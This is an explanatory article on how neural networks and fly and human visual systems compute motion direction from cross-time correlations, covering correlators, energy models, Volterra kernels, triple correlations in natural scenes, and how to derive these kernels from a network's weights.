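# Recovering the Temporal Correlations a Neural Network Computes from Its Activations

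## How a network can tell direction from signals at different times

In motion detection, an eye, a brain or an artificial neural network computes which way something is moving from changes in light. Each light sensor measures only the brightness at its own location over time, so finding the direction requires comparing measurements from different locations at different times. Telling a rising scale from a falling one is a similar problem, because both contain the same notes in a different order.

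An artificial neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer is a group of units that take numbers from the layer before, weight and add them, and usually pass the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A unit's activation is the number it puts out for a given input at a given moment. Training sets the weights, and nobody specifies which comparisons across time the network makes. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, can be used to find them. For motion, this means finding which products of signal values, from which places and moments, the output depends on. A product of values from different moments is a cross-time correlation, and two sensors are enough to show why detecting direction requires one.

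### Why a weighted sum is not enough

Suppose sensor 1 is on the left and sensor 2 is on the right, with signals s₁ and s₂. Each measures brightness relative to its average, so grey is 0, a bright dot is +1 and a dark dot is −1. A dot takes one time step to cross from one sensor to the other. A bright dot moving right produces a pulse in s₁ at time 0 and in s₂ at time 1, and one moving left produces them in the opposite order. Sensor 1 registers a single pulse in both cases, so the direction can only be determined by comparing the timing of that pulse with the timing of the pulse from sensor 2.

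Adding the two signals does not solve the problem, even with a delay on one of them. With a one-step delay on the first signal, the sum is L(t) = s₁(t−1) + s₂(t). For rightward motion, the delayed and direct pulses coincide, and L is 2 for one step. For leftward motion, they arrive separately, and L is 1 at times 0 and 2. The peaks differ, but the total over time is 2 in both cases. Other weights and delays change the peaks but leave the totals for the two directions equal, because the time average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, and neither sensor's average depends on the dot's direction. If both signals have mean zero, the output does too.

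The vision researcher Jenny Read had always thought that a suitably built linear filter could detect the direction of motion. Jenny Read Research's *Direction selectivity requires nonlinearity* describes the simulation that changed her mind. A blurred spot passes over a filter whose most sensitive position shifts over time to match leftward motion. The response peaks much higher for leftward than for rightward motion, but its total over time is the same for both. A robot that turned its head left by an angle equal to the filter's output would therefore turn left by the same amount whichever way the object moved.

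Whether such a filter counts as direction-selective depends partly on the definition. Reichardt (1987), in *Evaluation of optical motion information by movement detectors*, requires the time-averaged response to be positive for the preferred direction and zero or negative for the opposite one. No linear filter meets that standard. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, also call linear filters direction-selective, because their momentary responses to the two directions differ so much. Under either definition, a nonlinear step must follow the filter before the average can distinguish the two directions. Squaring L is enough, since the squares sum to 4 for rightward motion and 2 for leftward.

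The delay is also necessary. Without it, a detector can use only pairs of simultaneous values, s₁(t) and s₂(t). When a rigid pattern moves in reverse, the two sensors receive the same pairs in the opposite order, so any function of those pairs, even a nonlinear one, has the same average for both directions. For the dot, the undelayed product s₁(t)·s₂(t) is 0 at all times.

### The correlator

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt put the two ingredients together in 1956, in a model of how the beetle *Chlorophanus* turns when its surroundings move. The Hassenstein–Reichardt correlator delays the signal from one place, multiplies it by the undelayed signal from the neighbouring place, and subtracts the mirror image of that product:

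R(t) = s₁(t−τ)·s₂(t) − s₁(t)·s₂(t−τ)

Ramos-Traslosheros, Henning and Silies explain in *Motion detection* that the delay τ makes the two pulses arrive at one multiplier together for motion in the preferred direction and at different times for motion in the opposite direction. With τ equal to one step, the pulses meet at time 1, and R is 0 at all other times.

| Dot | s₁ | s₂ | s₁(0)·s₂(1) | s₁(1)·s₂(0) | R(1) |
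|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, moving right | +1 at time 0 | +1 at time 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bright, moving left | +1 at time 1 | +1 at time 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Dark, moving right | −1 at time 0 | −1 at time 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Moving right, bright at sensor 1 and dark at sensor 2 | +1 at time 0 | −1 at time 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The product of two negative numbers is positive, so a dark dot produces the same output as a bright dot. A dot that turns from bright to dark as it moves right produces the output for leftward motion. Human observers often make the same mistake with patterns that invert their contrast at every step, an illusion called reverse-phi.

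A single product already separates the two directions of a bright dot, giving +1 for one and 0 for the other. Subtracting the mirror product helps when both sensors receive the same signal, as when a lamp flickers over the whole scene. The single product s(t−τ)·s(t) can then have a nonzero average unrelated to motion. The mirror product has the same value, so the difference is 0 at every moment.

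For striped patterns the average output has a compact form. Let the brightness at sensor 1 vary as sin(ωt) and at sensor 2 as sin(ωt − φ), so that a positive φ (up to half a cycle) means that the right sensor lags, as it does for rightward motion. Multiplying out and averaging gives

average of R = sin(φ)·sin(ωτ)

If the two products are added instead of subtracted, the average becomes cos(φ)·cos(ωτ), which is the same for φ and −φ and so carries no information about direction. Reichardt uses this contrast to interpret a 1974 experiment by Pick. Pick attached a flying fly to a device that measured its turning force and placed two narrow vertical lamps in front of it. Each lamp flickered sinusoidally, with a phase shift between the two. The direction-sensitive part of the fly's average turning force closely followed sin(φ). Reichardt takes this, together with other experiments, as evidence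 that the fly relies on products of two signals. However, the experiment cannot rule out products of three signals, because the product of three sinusoids of the same frequency averages to zero whatever their phases.

Van Santen and Sperling (1984), in *Temporal covariance model of human motion perception*, tested an elaborated version of the correlator on people. Subjects watched adjacent vertical bars whose brightness varied independently and reported whether the motion was to the left or right. Their performance depended on the product of the amplitudes of neighbouring bars, as expected if the detector multiplies its inputs.

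The formula also shows that the correlator's output depends on stripe width and contrast as well as speed, so the output alone does not give the speed. The frequency ω is 2π times the pattern's speed divided by the width of its stripes, so wide stripes moving fast and narrow stripes moving slowly can produce the same sin(ωτ). Flies show the same ambiguity, since the speed at which they respond most strongly grows in proportion to the stripe width. Doubling the contrast doubles both factors of each product, which makes the output four times as large even though the speed is unchanged.

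### The same product from sums and squares

Units in an ordinary layer add their inputs and do not multiply them with one another. (Attention layers, the part of a transformer that compares positions in a sequence, are an exception.) A network can still obtain a product by squaring sums:

¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²] = ab

With a = b = 1 the left side is ¼(4 − 0) = 1. With a = 1 and b = −1 it is ¼(0 − 4) = −1.

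Adelson and Bergen's motion-energy model works this way, though they derived it from a plot of position against time. In such a plot, a moving bar becomes a slanted strip whose slant gives its velocity, so detecting motion is the same problem as detecting a tilted line in a still image. A linear filter with slanted weights responds best to a strip with the same slant, but its output swings between positive and negative as a striped pattern drifts past, and a black bar gives the negative of what a white bar gives. Adelson and Bergen therefore take two filters with the same slant, a quarter of a cycle out of step, and add the squares of their outputs. This sum is the motion energy for one direction. Since sin² + cos² = 1, it stays constant and positive for a steadily drifting grating, and it is the same for black and white bars. The last stage subtracts leftward energy from rightward energy.

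A slanted filter is awkward to build directly, because every position needs its own time course. Adelson and Bergen assemble it from four simpler filters that have no slant, combining each of two spatial profiles with each of two time courses, one slower than the other. With two point sensors and a pure delay, the four outputs are A = s₁(t), A′ = s₁(t−τ), B = s₂(t) and B′ = s₂(t−τ). The rest is school algebra:

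rightward energy = (A′ + B)² + (A − B′)²

leftward energy = (A + B′)² + (A′ − B)²

difference = 4(A′B − AB′) = 4R

All the squares of single terms cancel, and four times the correlator remains. For the bright dot moving right, the rightward energy summed over time is 6 and the leftward energy 2, a difference of 4. (The leftward energy is not 0 because these filters are crude; smoother ones come closer.)

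A single correlator matches the energy model exactly if each slanted filter is a sum of two simple filters. With three or more, no single correlator reproduces the model, but a sum of correlators always does, as Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) point out in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*. Thresholds between the stages also break the equivalence. Even when the final outputs are identical, the intermediate stages differ, because no stage of the correlator carries rightward energy alone, as the basic energy stage does. Emerson (1992) uses this difference to compare the two models with direction-selective cells in the visual cortex, since measurements at the basic energy stage can distinguish the models even when their outputs are identical. In an artificial network, every intermediate activation can be compared in the same way.

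### A general description of which correlations matter

The correlator and the energy model are two recipes for one set of products. To describe the products without choosing a recipe, Clark and Fitzgerald use a Volterra series, which extends the familiar power series from numbers to signals with a history. In discrete time steps it reads

r(t) = K₀ + Σ Kᵢ(τ₁)·sᵢ(t−τ₁) + Σ Kᵢⱼ(τ₁,τ₂)·sᵢ(t−τ₁)·sⱼ(t−τ₂) + Σ Kᵢⱼₖ(τ₁,τ₂,τ₃)·sᵢ(t−τ₁)·sⱼ(t−τ₂)·sₖ(t−τ₃) + …

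where each sum runs over all sensors and all delays. K₀ is a constant output. Each K after it is a kernel, a table of weights. The linear kernel Kᵢ gives the weight of every delayed input, the pairwise kernel Kᵢⱼ the weight of every product of two delayed inputs, and the kernels after that the weights of products of three, four and more. The number of factors is the order of the correlation. (Vision scientists also speak of "second-order motion", but mean something else by it: motion of contrast or texture.) Constant and linear terms carry no direction, for the reasons that sank the weighted sum, so the pairwise term is the lowest that can.

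Only one part of the pairwise kernel does the work. Products of a sensor with itself drop out, since one sensor cannot distinguish left from right on average. That leaves K₁₂(τ₁,τ₂), the weight of s₁(t−τ₁)·s₂(t−τ₂). Any such table splits into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the two delays change places, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign:

K₁₂(τ₁,τ₂) = ½[K₁₂(τ₁,τ₂) + K₁₂(τ₂,τ₁)] + ½[K₁₂(τ₁,τ₂) − K₁₂(τ₂,τ₁)]

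Reversing the motion swaps the two delays. This leaves the symmetric part's average output unchanged and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part's, so only the antisymmetric part's average output depends on direction. The correlator is the simplest case, with K₁₂(τ,0) = +1, K₁₂(0,τ) = −1 and zeros everywhere else. A single multiplier without its mirror image has K₁₂(τ,0) = 1 and K₁₂(0,τ) = 0, which is half a correlator plus a symmetric part of ½ at both pairs of delays. Its outputs for the bright dot are therefore ½ + ½ = 1 in one direction and ½ − ½ = 0 in the other.

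The series also covers mechanisms that do not look like multiplication. In Horace Barlow and William Levick's 1965 model of the rabbit's retina, motion in the unwanted direction triggers a delayed inhibition that cancels the next signal. Clark and Fitzgerald note that expanding this model to low order again gives a single multiplier. Reichardt restricts the expansion to systems that respond smoothly, do not change over time and have a finite memory. A unit that cuts off negative values has a corner in its response, which a polynomial can only approximate over some range of inputs.

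Such a unit also shows why "pairwise" is seldom the whole answer. Let a = s₁(t−1) and b = s₂(t), and take a unit that puts out a + b − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. It gives 1 for the bright dot moving right and 0 for the other three dots in the table. As long as a and b take only the values −1, 0 and +1, its output equals exactly

¼(ab + a²b + ab² + a²b²)

Here the pairwise product has no more weight than either of the two triple products or the fourfold product. A network of ordinary units can therefore depend on higher-order correlations even if none of its parts is obviously dedicated to computing them.

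### Present, decodable, used

"The network works with this correlation" can mean that the correlation is present in the input, that someone can decode it from the activations, or that the output depends on it.

A network's input contains correlations across space and time whether or not the network uses them. Neighbouring points in natural scenes tend to have similar brightness, so when the scene moves, the brightness at one point is correlated with the brightness at nearby points at other times. Clark and Fitzgerald add that moving scenes also contain triple correlations.

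Researchers test what can be decoded from a network by training a probe, a small readout that predicts some quantity, such as direction of motion, from recorded activations. A very flexible probe could recover direction from the raw frames, before the network has computed anything, which is a reason to prefer linear probes. No linear probe can tell left from right using A, A′, B and B′ at the moment the dot reaches its second sensor if both bright and dark dots occur, because swapping bright for dark flips the sign of every weighted sum. A linear probe can do so using the four squared sums of the energy model. A linear probe's success is therefore evidence of some of what the network has computed up to that layer, but it doesn't show what later layers use.

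The amount of information in the activations is also a poor guide. Clark and Fitzgerald imagine a system that encodes the speed of motion precisely but not its direction. The system holds many bits about the motion and lacks only the one for direction. Estimating velocity from it by guessing the direction gives a root-mean-square error of √2 times the true speed, which is worse than always estimating zero.

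We can test whether the output depends on a correlation by changing something inside the network, for example by removing a unit or by replacing or scaling its activation, and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a network's task is to report overall brightness, and one of its units computes R but has outgoing weights of zero. Setting R to zero doesn't change the output, even though a probe can read the direction from R without error.

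Networks can have too many components for researchers to change each in turn. Attribution estimates each component's contribution with less computation, usually from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a component changes slightly. Correlations are difficult for attribution because they involve products of signals. If the output is ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, so the estimated contribution of a (its value times its gradient) is ab. The estimate for b is also ab, and the two add up to twice the output. Removing a and b separately gives the same double count, since each removal eliminates the whole product. Credit for the product belongs to the pair, which a method that scores one input at a time cannot represent.

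### Why motion makes a good test

Vision scientists have spent some seventy years describing algorithms for detecting motion, so a researcher studying a network trained on motion has candidates to look for, unlike in most tasks. The candidates include the correlator, the energy model, the Barlow–Levick model and the gradient model. The gradient model divides the rate at which brightness changes over time by the rate at which it changes across space. For a rigidly moving pattern, this ratio is the velocity, apart from its sign. The ratio becomes unreliable when the measurements are noisy and the spatial change is close to zero.

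According to Clark and Fitzgerald, Potters and Bialek showed theoretically in 1994 that the best possible motion estimator resembles the gradient model when signals are clean and the correlator when they are noisy, under certain assumptions about the statistics of motion, contrast and noise. The two models respond differently to gratings of various widths and speeds, so experimenters could test whether flies switch from one to the other. The experimenters recorded from fly neurons over a wide range of contrasts and light levels, and the responses stayed correlator-like even when the signal was much cleaner, so the theory's prediction was wrong for flies.

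A list of candidate mechanisms may not include the right one. Insect researchers long favoured the correlator, which amplifies motion in the preferred direction, while retina researchers favoured Barlow and Levick's model, which suppresses motion in the opposite direction. According to Ramos-Traslosheros and colleagues, recordings from the first direction-selective cells in the fruit fly's visual system suggest that these cells use both mechanisms together.

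## Correlations among three or more points

The correlator and the energy model multiply signal values two at a time. Products of three values, called triple correlations, can make a motion estimate more accurate when light and dark have different statistics, as they do in natural scenes. A network trained on natural scenes may therefore use triple correlations.

### Light edges and dark edges

When a bright region advances over a dark one, its front is a light edge. When a dark region advances over a bright one, the front is a dark edge. Let bright be +1 and dark −1, and let an edge take one time step to cross from one sensor to the other. The pairwise detector is the correlator with a one-step delay:

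R(t) = s₁(t−1)·s₂(t) − s₁(t)·s₂(t−1)

A triple detector can have the same mirror-image form:

T(t) = s₁(t−1)·s₁(t)·s₂(t) − s₂(t−1)·s₂(t)·s₁(t)

The table gives both outputs at the moment the edge reaches its second sensor.

| Edge | s₁(t−1), s₁(t) | s₂(t−1), s₂(t) | R | T | R + T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, moving right | +1, +1 | −1, +1 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Dark, moving right | −1, −1 | +1, −1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
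| Light, moving left | −1, +1 | +1, +1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Dark, moving left | +1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

R gives the direction of both light and dark edges. T alone is ambiguous, because a light edge moving right and a dark edge moving left both give T = +2. At this moment, R + T responds only to light edges, and R − T responds only to dark edges.

One step earlier, when a rightward edge reaches sensor 1, R is already +2 for both kinds of edge and T is still 0. Over the whole passage, R + T therefore adds up to 6 for a light edge and 2 for a dark one. Adding a second triple detector, U(t) = s₁(t−1)·s₂(t−1)·[s₁(t) − s₂(t)], cancels the remaining response to a dark edge. U is +2 for a light edge and −2 for a dark one at the earlier step, and 0 for both at the later step, so R + T + U is 4 at both steps for a light edge and 0 at both for a dark one.

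Clark, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2014) found that fly and human visual systems use triple correlations to encode an edge's direction together with its polarity (whether it is light or dark).

### Which orders the best estimate contains

Velocity estimates are usually judged by their mean squared error. The estimate that minimizes this error is the average of the true velocity over all the situations that could have produced the observed signals, with each situation weighted by its probability.

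*Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing* (Potters and Bialek, 1994) works out this estimate for an observer with noisy light sensors who turns at random in a changing scene. It builds on the work of Poggio and Reichardt, who used the Volterra series to identify the antisymmetric pairwise term as the simplest one that carries direction, but left open why a visual system should stop at that term. Potters and Bialek explain that the pairwise term dominates when the signals are weak compared with the noise. The best estimator then depends on the images only through their pairwise correlations, however irregular the images are in other respects.

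With clean signals, the higher orders matter. The best estimate then has the form N/(c + M). N adds up the products of spatial and temporal brightness changes across the visual field, M adds up the squared spatial changes, and c is a constant that is larger when the observer usually turns slowly. For small M, this expands to

N/c − N·M/c² + …

A network that divides its motion signal by a measure of contrast is using fourth-order correlations. Suppose its estimate is N/(c + M), where N is the motion signal, M measures contrast, and c is a constant. When M is small compared with c, the estimate is approximately N/c − NM/c². N and M are both sums of pairwise products, so NM is a sum of fourfold products. Subtracting this term keeps the output from growing too fast with contrast. For example, when c = N = M = 1, the estimate is ½. Doubling the contrast quadruples N and M but raises the estimate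 to only 4/5, whereas a pure correlator's output would quadruple.

Potters and Bialek assumed Gaussian-distributed contrasts when they computed the full series, and every term had even order. In *Symmetries in stimulus statistics shape the form of visual motion estimators*, Fitzgerald, Katsov and colleagues (2011) showed that this follows from a symmetry. Suppose that swapping light and dark in any scene gives an equally probable scene with the same motion, and that the sensor noise is also symmetric. Then the signals s and −s are equally likely at each velocity, so the best estimate must be the same for both. Changing the sign of every signal multiplies a term of order n by (−1)ⁿ. This leaves even-order terms unchanged but flips the sign of odd-order terms, such as triple correlations, so the odd-order weights must be zero.

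If light and dark are not interchangeable, the odd terms can help. Fitzgerald and colleagues computed the best kernels for patterns of moving random dots. The pairwise kernel had the same shape whether 40, 50 or 60 percent of the dots were dark. The triple kernel vanished at 50 percent and had opposite signs at 40 and 60 percent. When dark dots are rarer, three dark values line up by chance less often than three light ones, so a negative triple product is better evidence of rightward motion than a positive one.

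The symmetry also limits what an experiment can show. Drifting gratings have the same statistics when light and dark are swapped, so odd-order correlations contribute nothing to the average response, even in a system that relies on triple correlations for other stimuli. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that most earlier motion experiments used stimuli with this symmetry.

### A scene with rare bright points

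Natural scenes contain a few points that are much brighter than average and many that are slightly darker, so the distribution of contrast is skewed, with a long tail on the bright side. As a simple example, suppose each point independently has contrast +3 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise. The mean contrast is 0, the mean square is 3 and the mean cube is (27 − 3)/4 = 6. If the contrasts were distributed symmetrically around 0, the mean cube would be 0.

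Now let the scene move left or right, each equally often, by one sensor spacing per time step, and consider the triple detector

Q(t) = s₁(t−1)²·s₂(t) − s₂(t−1)²·s₁(t)

For rightward motion, sensor 2 receives the value that sensor 1 received one step earlier, so the first product is the cube of a single contrast and averages 6. The second product combines two unrelated points and averages 3 × 0 = 0. Q therefore averages +6 for rightward motion and −6 for leftward motion, while R averages +3 and −3.

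Both detectors indicate the direction, but the combination with the smallest squared error subtracts Q. If +1 stands for right and −1 for left, it is (5R − Q)/24. Subtracting Q helps because R depends on which points pass as well as on the motion. A bright point moving right adds 9 to R and 27 to Q, while a dark one adds 1 to R and −1 to Q. They therefore add 18 and 6 to 5R − Q, so a bright point counts three times as much as a dark one, compared with nine times in R.

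The correlation coefficient between the estimate and the true direction is 0.55 for R alone and 0.61 for the combination. It is −0.38 for −Q alone, so someone who examined only this triple term, with the sign it has in the best estimator, would conclude that it points the wrong way.

### How much accuracy the extra correlations add

Fitzgerald and Clark (2015), in *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation*, measured the benefit with photographs of natural scenes. They moved rows of pixels past simulated light sensors modelled on those of the fruit fly and spaced 5.1° apart. They simulated a million short motions, half of them mirror images of the other half, with velocities from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 90° per second. They measured accuracy as the correlation coefficient between the estimated and true velocities.

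The baseline correlator had a slow and a fast filter at each sensor instead of delayed and undelayed signals. Fitzgerald and Clark kept these filters fixed and changed how the circuit combined their outputs. They chose the weights by least squares on half of the motions and tested them on the other half. Their five circuits are based on features of the fly's visual system.

| Circuit | Change to the correlator | Weights | Result |
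|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end nonlinearity | Reshapes the distribution of each sensor's signal before the correlator | Three preset shapes | All three beat the correlator |
| Four quadrants | Splits each filtered signal into positive and negative parts and weights the four pairings separately | 4 | The best single pairing already beats the correlator |
| Two-signal polynomial | Replaces the multiplication with a polynomial of up to fourth order | 14 | More accurate than the four quadrants |
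| Four-signal polynomial | Combines both filtered signals from both sensors | 69 | A further, fairly small gain |
| Six-signal polynomial | Adds a third sensor | 209 | 92% more accurate than the correlator |

The four-quadrant circuit is the closest to an ordinary artificial network, whose units often turn negative numbers into zero and so split light from dark in the same way. Let x be the slow signal from one sensor and y the fast signal from its neighbour, and let [x]₊ and [x]₋ be the positive and negative parts of x. Then

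[x]₊·[y]₊ = ¼(xy + x|y| + |x|y + |x||y|)

[x]₋·[y]₋ = ¼(xy − x|y| − |x|y + |x||y|)

Adding all four pairings with equal weights leaves only xy, the correlator. Unequal weights leave some of the other terms. The terms x|y| and |x|y change sign when light and dark are swapped, so they behave like triple products. Approximating |x| by even powers of x turns |x|y into x²y and higher odd orders. The most accurate single pairing was the product of the negative parts of both signals. Fitzgerald and Clark found that nearly all the accuracy of the full four-quadrant circuit came from the correlator plus one family of odd-order terms, which weights positive and negative slow signals differently.

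The two-signal polynomial did even better, so splitting the signal cleanly into light and dark is not the best way to exploit the asymmetry. The polynomial's largest gain came from adding third-order terms.

To see which products mattered in the largest circuit, Fitzgerald and Clark used lasso regression, which penalizes the size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. With only 16 of the 209 terms, the circuit was 68 percent more accurate than the correlator. Six of the 16 were pairwise products, eight were triple products and two were fourfold products spanning all three sensors. Most of the triple products had the form of Q, with one signal squared and multiplied by its neighbour. Some of the improvement comes from averaging over a third location rather than from higher-order products. The six-signal circuit was only slightly more accurate than the average of two neighbouring four-signal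 circuits.

The front-end circuit improves accuracy without using the difference between light and dark. A pairwise detector's errors depend on how often extreme contrasts occur, which is measured by kurtosis. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and was 9.6 for the simulated sensor signals. Forcing the signals into a Gaussian, uniform or two-valued distribution lowered it to 3, 1.8 or 1, respectively. The uniform distribution gave the best estimates, even though the two-valued one has the lowest kurtosis. This is because reducing the signals to two values also destroyed some of the spatial correlations that help the correlator. All three reshapings removed most of the asymmetry between light and dark, so they also removed the benefit of treating the two differently.

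Fitzgerald and Clark also compared the circuits' predictions with how real flies turn in response to stimuli that contain triple correlations but no pairwise ones. The four-quadrant circuit and the three polynomials correctly predicted the direction of the turns, although they were fitted only for accuracy on natural scenes. Flies turn in the opposite direction when the triple correlation changes sign, and the front-end circuits failed to reproduce this reversal.

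### Cancelling variability caused by the scene

Fitzgerald and Clark tuned model circuits, so their results do not show that a fly's own triple correlations help it estimate velocity. In *Asymmetric ON-OFF processing of visual motion cancels variability* (2019), Chen, Mandel and colleagues tested whether they do. ("ON" and "OFF" refer to signals of brightening and darkening.) They estimated the pairwise and triple kernels from how 72 flies turned while watching random black-and-white patterns, applied the kernels to natural panoramas moving at known velocities, and correlated the predicted turning with the true velocity.

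| Predicted turning from | Correlation with true velocity |
|---|---|
| Pairwise kernel alone | 0.44 |
| Triple kernel alone | −0.14 |
| Both, as measured in the flies | 0.54 |
| Both, with the best relative weight | 0.56 |

As in the miniature scene, the triple term alone points slightly in the wrong direction, yet adding it to the pairwise term improves the estimate by roughly a quarter. Chen and colleagues subtracted the part of the pairwise response that velocity explains and found that the remainder was strongly anticorrelated with the triple response, so the triple term was cancelling variation that came from the scene. Pairwise signals grow with the variance of a scene's contrast and triple signals with its skewness, and natural scenes with high variance tend to be strongly skewed. The flies' own balance between the two terms was also close to optimal.

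To find out which property of the scenes was responsible, Chen and colleagues generated artificial images with chosen statistics. When the images matched natural scenes only in the mean and variance of their contrast, the triple term was close to zero and didn't improve the estimate. When they also matched the positive skewness of natural scenes, the term helped about as much as it did with the real ones. With negatively skewed images, which have a few very dark points, it made the estimate worse. Positive skewness is therefore enough for this kernel to help.

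The benefit also depends on how the eye or network preprocesses the image. Chen and colleagues computed contrast relative to the average brightness of the surroundings. The triple term helped most when the surroundings were about 30° wide and did harm when they were wider than 40°. Whether a given triple kernel helps or hurts a network could therefore depend on how the network normalizes its input.

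A term that contributes little to the output can still improve accuracy considerably. Chen and colleagues note that the largest reported turn in response to a purely triple-correlated stimulus was less than 20 percent of the response to a pairwise one. Yet in Fitzgerald and Clark's simulations, a detector for that triple correlation improved accuracy by more than 30 percent. A researcher who ranked a network's components by the size of their output could easily discard the triple term.

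### From a useful correlation to one a network uses

Theories of optimal motion estimation suggest what to look for inside a network that has learned to estimate motion well. Their record in biology is mixed. *Optimal Local Estimates of Visual Motion in a Natural Environment* (2021) reports that, over most of the natural range of signals, the best local estimator has the same biases as neurons and behaviour, so apparent errors of perception may be part of an optimal strategy. Clark and Fitzgerald describe a small network, based on the fly's motion circuit, that learned to estimate velocity or direction. It developed separate light and dark channels without being instructed to, and it resembled the fly most closely when trained with a lot of noise.

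Other predictions have failed. Models tuned to natural scenes respond to triple correlations much as flies and fish do, but humans respond differently. The triple kernel that Chen and colleagues measured in flies mostly agreed in sign with the kernels of Fitzgerald and Clark's tuned circuits, but it was much smaller for products that span long delays. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fly may be suboptimal at long delays, or that the tuned circuits were unrealistic because their time filters were fixed.

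Clark and Fitzgerald offer two possible explanations for the flies that stayed correlator-like with clean signals, contrary to Potters and Bialek's prediction. An estimator that changes form with the noise level may be hard to evolve. Alternatively, differences between natural scenes may cause so much error that the flies never get a clean signal, in the theory's sense, in their natural environment. In the second case, the theory describes the wrong problem, and a researcher who misjudged a network's training data or objective could make the same mistake.

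Even a theory that describes the right problem shows only that a correlation would help, not that a given trained network uses it. The network may reach similar accuracy another way, such as by reshaping its inputs as the front-end circuit does, or training may have stopped well short of the best solution. Also, if the developers randomly inverted the contrast of the training clips, light and dark would be interchangeable, and the best estimator for those clips would contain no triple terms even though the original scenes were skewed.

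## Calculating correlations from a network's weights

Researchers can calculate a network's kernels from its weights, without running it on any stimulus, as long as its units respond smoothly and its inputs stay small. Wray and Green (1994), in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*, derived the formula for a network with one hidden layer of units between its input and output.

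### The formula for one hidden layer

The network's input is a window of recent values of a signal x. Hidden unit j adds a constant bⱼ (its bias) to its weighted sum before applying its nonlinear function σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

y(t) = Σⱼ cⱼ·σ(bⱼ + Σ_τ wⱼ(τ)·x(t−τ))

Let zⱼ stand for the inner sum over τ. A Taylor series describes a smooth function near a point through its derivatives at that point, so around the bias

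σ(bⱼ + zⱼ) = σ(bⱼ) + σ′(bⱼ)·zⱼ + ½σ″(bⱼ)·zⱼ² + ⅙σ‴(bⱼ)·zⱼ³ + …

Squaring zⱼ multiplies every delayed input by every other, with weights wⱼ(τ₁)·wⱼ(τ₂), and cubing it gives all the triple products. Collecting the terms of each order over all hidden units turns the output into a Volterra series whose n-th kernel is

Kₙ(τ₁,…,τₙ) = (1/n!)·Σⱼ cⱼ·σ⁽ⁿ⁾(bⱼ)·wⱼ(τ₁)·…·wⱼ(τₙ)

where σ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative. A unit's contribution to the pairwise kernel therefore depends on how sharply σ curves at the unit's bias. Wray and Green's networks used the S-shaped function tanh, whose second derivative at 0 is 0. Its fourth, sixth and all other even derivatives vanish there too, so a tanh network of this kind without biases has no even-order kernels and cannot contain a correlator.

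With two sensors, each unit has a separate set of weights for each. The weight of the product s₁(t−τ₁)·s₂(t−τ₂) is then

K₁₂(τ₁,τ₂) = Σⱼ cⱼ·σ″(bⱼ)·wⱼ₁(τ₁)·wⱼ₂(τ₂)

(The factor ½ disappears because this product occurs twice in the square.) Only the antisymmetric part of K₁₂ carries direction, and unit j contributes to it in proportion to

wⱼ₁(τ₁)·wⱼ₂(τ₂) − wⱼ₁(τ₂)·wⱼ₂(τ₁)

This difference is zero at every delay if the unit's weights have the same time course at both sensors, even if the weights are larger at one sensor. So at pairwise order, only units whose weights have different time courses at different places contribute information about direction, like the slanted filters of the energy model.

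Wray and Green tested the formula on a system with a known answer, a linear filter followed by squaring, which has only a pairwise kernel. They fed it 4,000 points of random noise, trained a tanh network to predict its output from a window of 50 inputs, and calculated the kernels from the trained weights. The resulting pairwise kernel was closer to the true one than the kernel from an established method based on input-output correlations, and its predictions for new noise nearly matched the system's output. This was a single comparison on a simple system. Wray and Green also used the network as a stand-in for the system, so a poorly trained network would have given them the wrong kernels. That source of error is absent when the network itself is being studied.

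### A correlator made of two units

Take two hidden units with the same bias b:

y(t) = σ(b + s₁(t−1) + s₂(t)) − σ(b + s₁(t) + s₂(t−1))

The formula gives K₁₂(1,0) = σ″(b) and K₁₂(0,1) = −σ″(b), which is a correlator of strength σ″(b). The series also contains linear terms and products of a sensor with itself, but these cancel over time because both units receive the same values from each sensor, one step apart.

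With tanh and b = −0.5, σ″(b) is 0.73, and the correlator prefers rightward motion. Changing b to +0.5 makes σ″(b) −0.73, so the correlator prefers leftward motion even though its connections are the same. The network's preferred direction therefore can't be determined from the connections without the biases.

The prediction is easy to check with a dot of contrast ε that moves right. Its two pulses reach the first unit together and the second unit separately, so the output summed over time is

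σ(b + 2ε) − 2σ(b + ε) + σ(b)

while the pairwise kernel predicts ε²·σ″(b). For leftward motion both change sign. For b = −0.5 the values are:

| Contrast of the dot | Predicted from the pairwise kernel | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.0073 | 0.0065 |
| −0.1 | 0.0073 | 0.0076 |
| +0.5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| +1 | 0.73 | −0.48 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

For faint dots, the prediction is off by at most about 12 percent, and the difference between bright and dark comes mainly from the triple kernel. For a full-contrast bright dot, the prediction has the wrong sign. The network's preferred direction for bright dots reverses above a contrast of 0.5, and the pairwise kernel does not show this reversal.

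Adding higher-order kernels improves the prediction only when the input is small enough. At a contrast of +0.5, adding the triple kernel changes the prediction to 0.11, and adding the fourfold kernel changes it to −0.03, approaching the true value of 0. At +1, the same two steps give 0.16 and −2.14. The series does not converge there because the Taylor series of tanh around −0.5 converges only while the weighted sum of the inputs is below about 1.65 in size, and the full-contrast dot produces a sum of 2. Wray and Green warn that truncating the series can badly harm the approximation, especially when its convergence is unknown.

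### Rectified units

A rectified unit turns negative numbers into zero, and the graph of its response is two straight lines joined at a kink. The second derivative is therefore 0 everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. For any unit whose bias is not exactly 0, the formula gives no kernel above the linear one.

Yet rectified units can detect direction. With b = −1, the two-unit network outputs +1 for a full-contrast bright dot moving right and −1 for one moving left, even though the formula gives zero for all its pairwise and higher kernels.

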